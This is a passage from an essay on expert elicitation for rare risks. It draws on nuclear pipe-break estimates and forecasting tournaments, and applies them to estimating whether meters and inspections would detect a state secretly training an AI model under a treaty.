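Agreement between separate panels is stronger evidence if the panels have different sources of information. The pipe studies are not fully independent. Bengt Lydell sat on the original panel and co-wrote the 2025 re-examination. *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (Dijamco, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nuclear industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) also calculated break frequencies and found them to be of a similar order of magnitude to the panel's. But EPRI used the same cracking model as the re-examination, so a fault in that model could affect both.

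Independent groups may also disagree. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 "superforecasters" with excellent records on short-range questions and 80 experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes. The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was about 1% among the superforecasters and about 6% among specialists in the relevant risks. Months of discussion, with prizes for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. When the organisers later scored questions that had been settled by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, so their scores were no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100. Engineers and former inspectors on a treaty panel could likewise do equally well on the seed questions and still disagree about the target question.

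### Which parts of a verification question have experts seen?

The power-meter question from earlier concerned a state that secretly trains a model on 20,000 H100-equivalents in a declared data centre, after two years and $1 billion of preparation. Experts know some parts of it much better than others:

| Part of the question | What some experts have seen | What probably none of them has seen |
|---|---|---|
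| The meter picks up training | Undisguised runs at large sites, and disguised runs on single GPUs | A disguised run at a site this large |
| The state prepares for two years | Well-funded hacking and smuggling | A government that has studied this meter and is trying to fool it |
| Inspectors enter at 48 hours' notice | Inspections of nuclear and missile sites | A host that can delete the evidence instead of moving it |
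| Inspectors confirm the training within 30 days | Forensic searches of seized computers | A search of a working data centre whose owner expected it |

The parts of an estimate that nobody has observed can account for nearly all of its uncertainty. Suppose trials show that the meter catches 90% of attempts by a team with a month to prepare, with a range of 85% to 95%. Experts think the meter would still catch half of those attempts if a state had two years to prepare, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. They also think inspectors would confirm 80% of alarms, with a range of 60% to 95%. The central estimate of the detection probability is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 36%.

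The estimate ranges from 34% to 38% when only the trial result is varied across its range, from 27% to 43% when only the inspectors' success is varied, and from 7% to 65% when only the effect of preparation is varied. Another hundred short trials would therefore improve the estimate very little. One trial that gave a well-funded team six months to beat the meter would be more useful, even if it covered only a few attempts.

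### Is a careful guess better than none?

Supporters of elicitation argue that governments have to decide anyway. Hanea, Hemming and Nane describe elicitation as a method for critical decisions when data are absent or uninformative. Without a panel, a minister would rely on an impression that nobody else can examine. The pipe panel wrote down its reasons, including the new corrosion problem, so later researchers knew why its estimates were higher than the record suggested and what evidence would lower them. Because the panel's estimates took the form of a distribution, Eide and colleagues could combine them with 252 reactor-years of data, which they couldn't have done with a phrase like "very unlikely". The NRC evidently still values the approach, because its staff have since tested draft guidance on formal elicitation in three pilot projects.

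Critics reply that precise numbers give false assurance because people repeat the numbers and forget the caveats. The pipe estimates are now part of a case for changing how reactors use fuel. EPRI cites them as evidence that the largest breaks are extremely unlikely, and argues that one kind of fuel damage is therefore not credible. EPRI also added new calculations, which NRC staff examined, but these share the panel's main weakness because no large break has ever occurred to test them.

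Computer models can be even more misleadingly precise than experts. NRC slides describe an extrapolation from simulated leaks that put the frequency of large breaks near 10⁻²⁶, and warn that such an extrapolation may not be realistic. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model omits a kind of damage that breaks large pipes once in 100 million reactor-years. That possibility alone adds 10⁻¹⁴ a year, a trillion times the calculated figure. A regulator can then learn almost nothing from the model's figure, because the risk depends almost entirely on whether the model is right.

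The same thing happens when a treaty panel multiplies the chances that each of several layers will miss a violation. Suppose the panel calculates that 1 attempt in 1,000 escapes detection. If there is a 5% chance that the state has an infallible method that nobody considered, the chance of escape is about 51 in 1,000.

The critics are right to object to single numbers and narrow intervals, but their case against elicitation itself is weaker, because the usual alternative is an undocumented guess with the same gaps. A careful estimate can still do harm if it replaces something better. For example, a government that would have insisted on more inspectors might accept fewer after reading that the detection probability is 85%. A panel should therefore state which decisions its estimate can and cannot support.

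### How can a panel report what it doesn't know?

Widening the interval is the simplest way to report ignorance, but it works only if experts have some idea of how wrong they might be. They can also state separately how likely it is that their whole analysis misses something important. Suppose a panel's distribution puts a 5% chance on a detection rate below 40%, and the panel thinks there is a 30% chance that the state has a method it hasn't considered. If the panel then treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance of a rate below 40% becomes

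0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 15.5%.

An expert who uses the flat distribution in that calculation to express ignorance about one attempt is implicitly fairly optimistic about three. If every detection rate for a single attempt is equally likely, and a state makes three attempts that are independent given that rate, the average chance of catching at least one is 75%. Experts who have no basis for a distribution can instead give just the limits they are willing to defend, such as "above zero and below 90%". Readers can then see that the panel has no view about where in that range the rate lies.

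Experts can use Klein's *premortem* to find evasion methods they have overlooked. The organiser tells them that the plan has already failed and gives them two minutes to write down why. A treaty panel might imagine that a state trained a forbidden model for three years and that the other parties found out only from a defector. The exercise, which Kahneman also endorses, lets people raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves, but it can't reveal a method that nobody on the panel is able to think of.

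Experts should also be free to skip questions. The NRC's panellists chose which ones to answer, and several covered only one of the two reactor types. If a chip engineer is asked about inspections, a blank is more informative than a guess, provided the report shows how many people answered.

### When should a panel meet again?

In 2008 the NRC planned to review its pipe estimates periodically as an international database of pipe failures grew and computer models improved. But the 2025 re-examination was prompted by a proposal to allow more highly enriched fuel, which would have put the old estimates to a new use. A treaty panel's estimates could go out of date much faster. New chips or training methods might change the power rhythm that a meter is designed to detect, and one discovered violation could reveal an evasion route nobody had considered. A government should reconvene the panel after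 such changes, and also if it loses access to certain buildings or wants to apply an old estimate to a different treaty.

Field trials can provide a less subjective trigger for a new elicitation. Before each trial, panellists would give a 90% interval for the result, and the organisers would announce in advance how many misses require a new elicitation. One miss in five trials is unremarkable, since a calibrated panel would have at least one about 41% of the time if the trials were independent. It would have two or more only about 8% of the time, so two misses would be a reasonable threshold. The new panel should include some people who weren't on the first, and they should give their own estimates before seeing the old ones.
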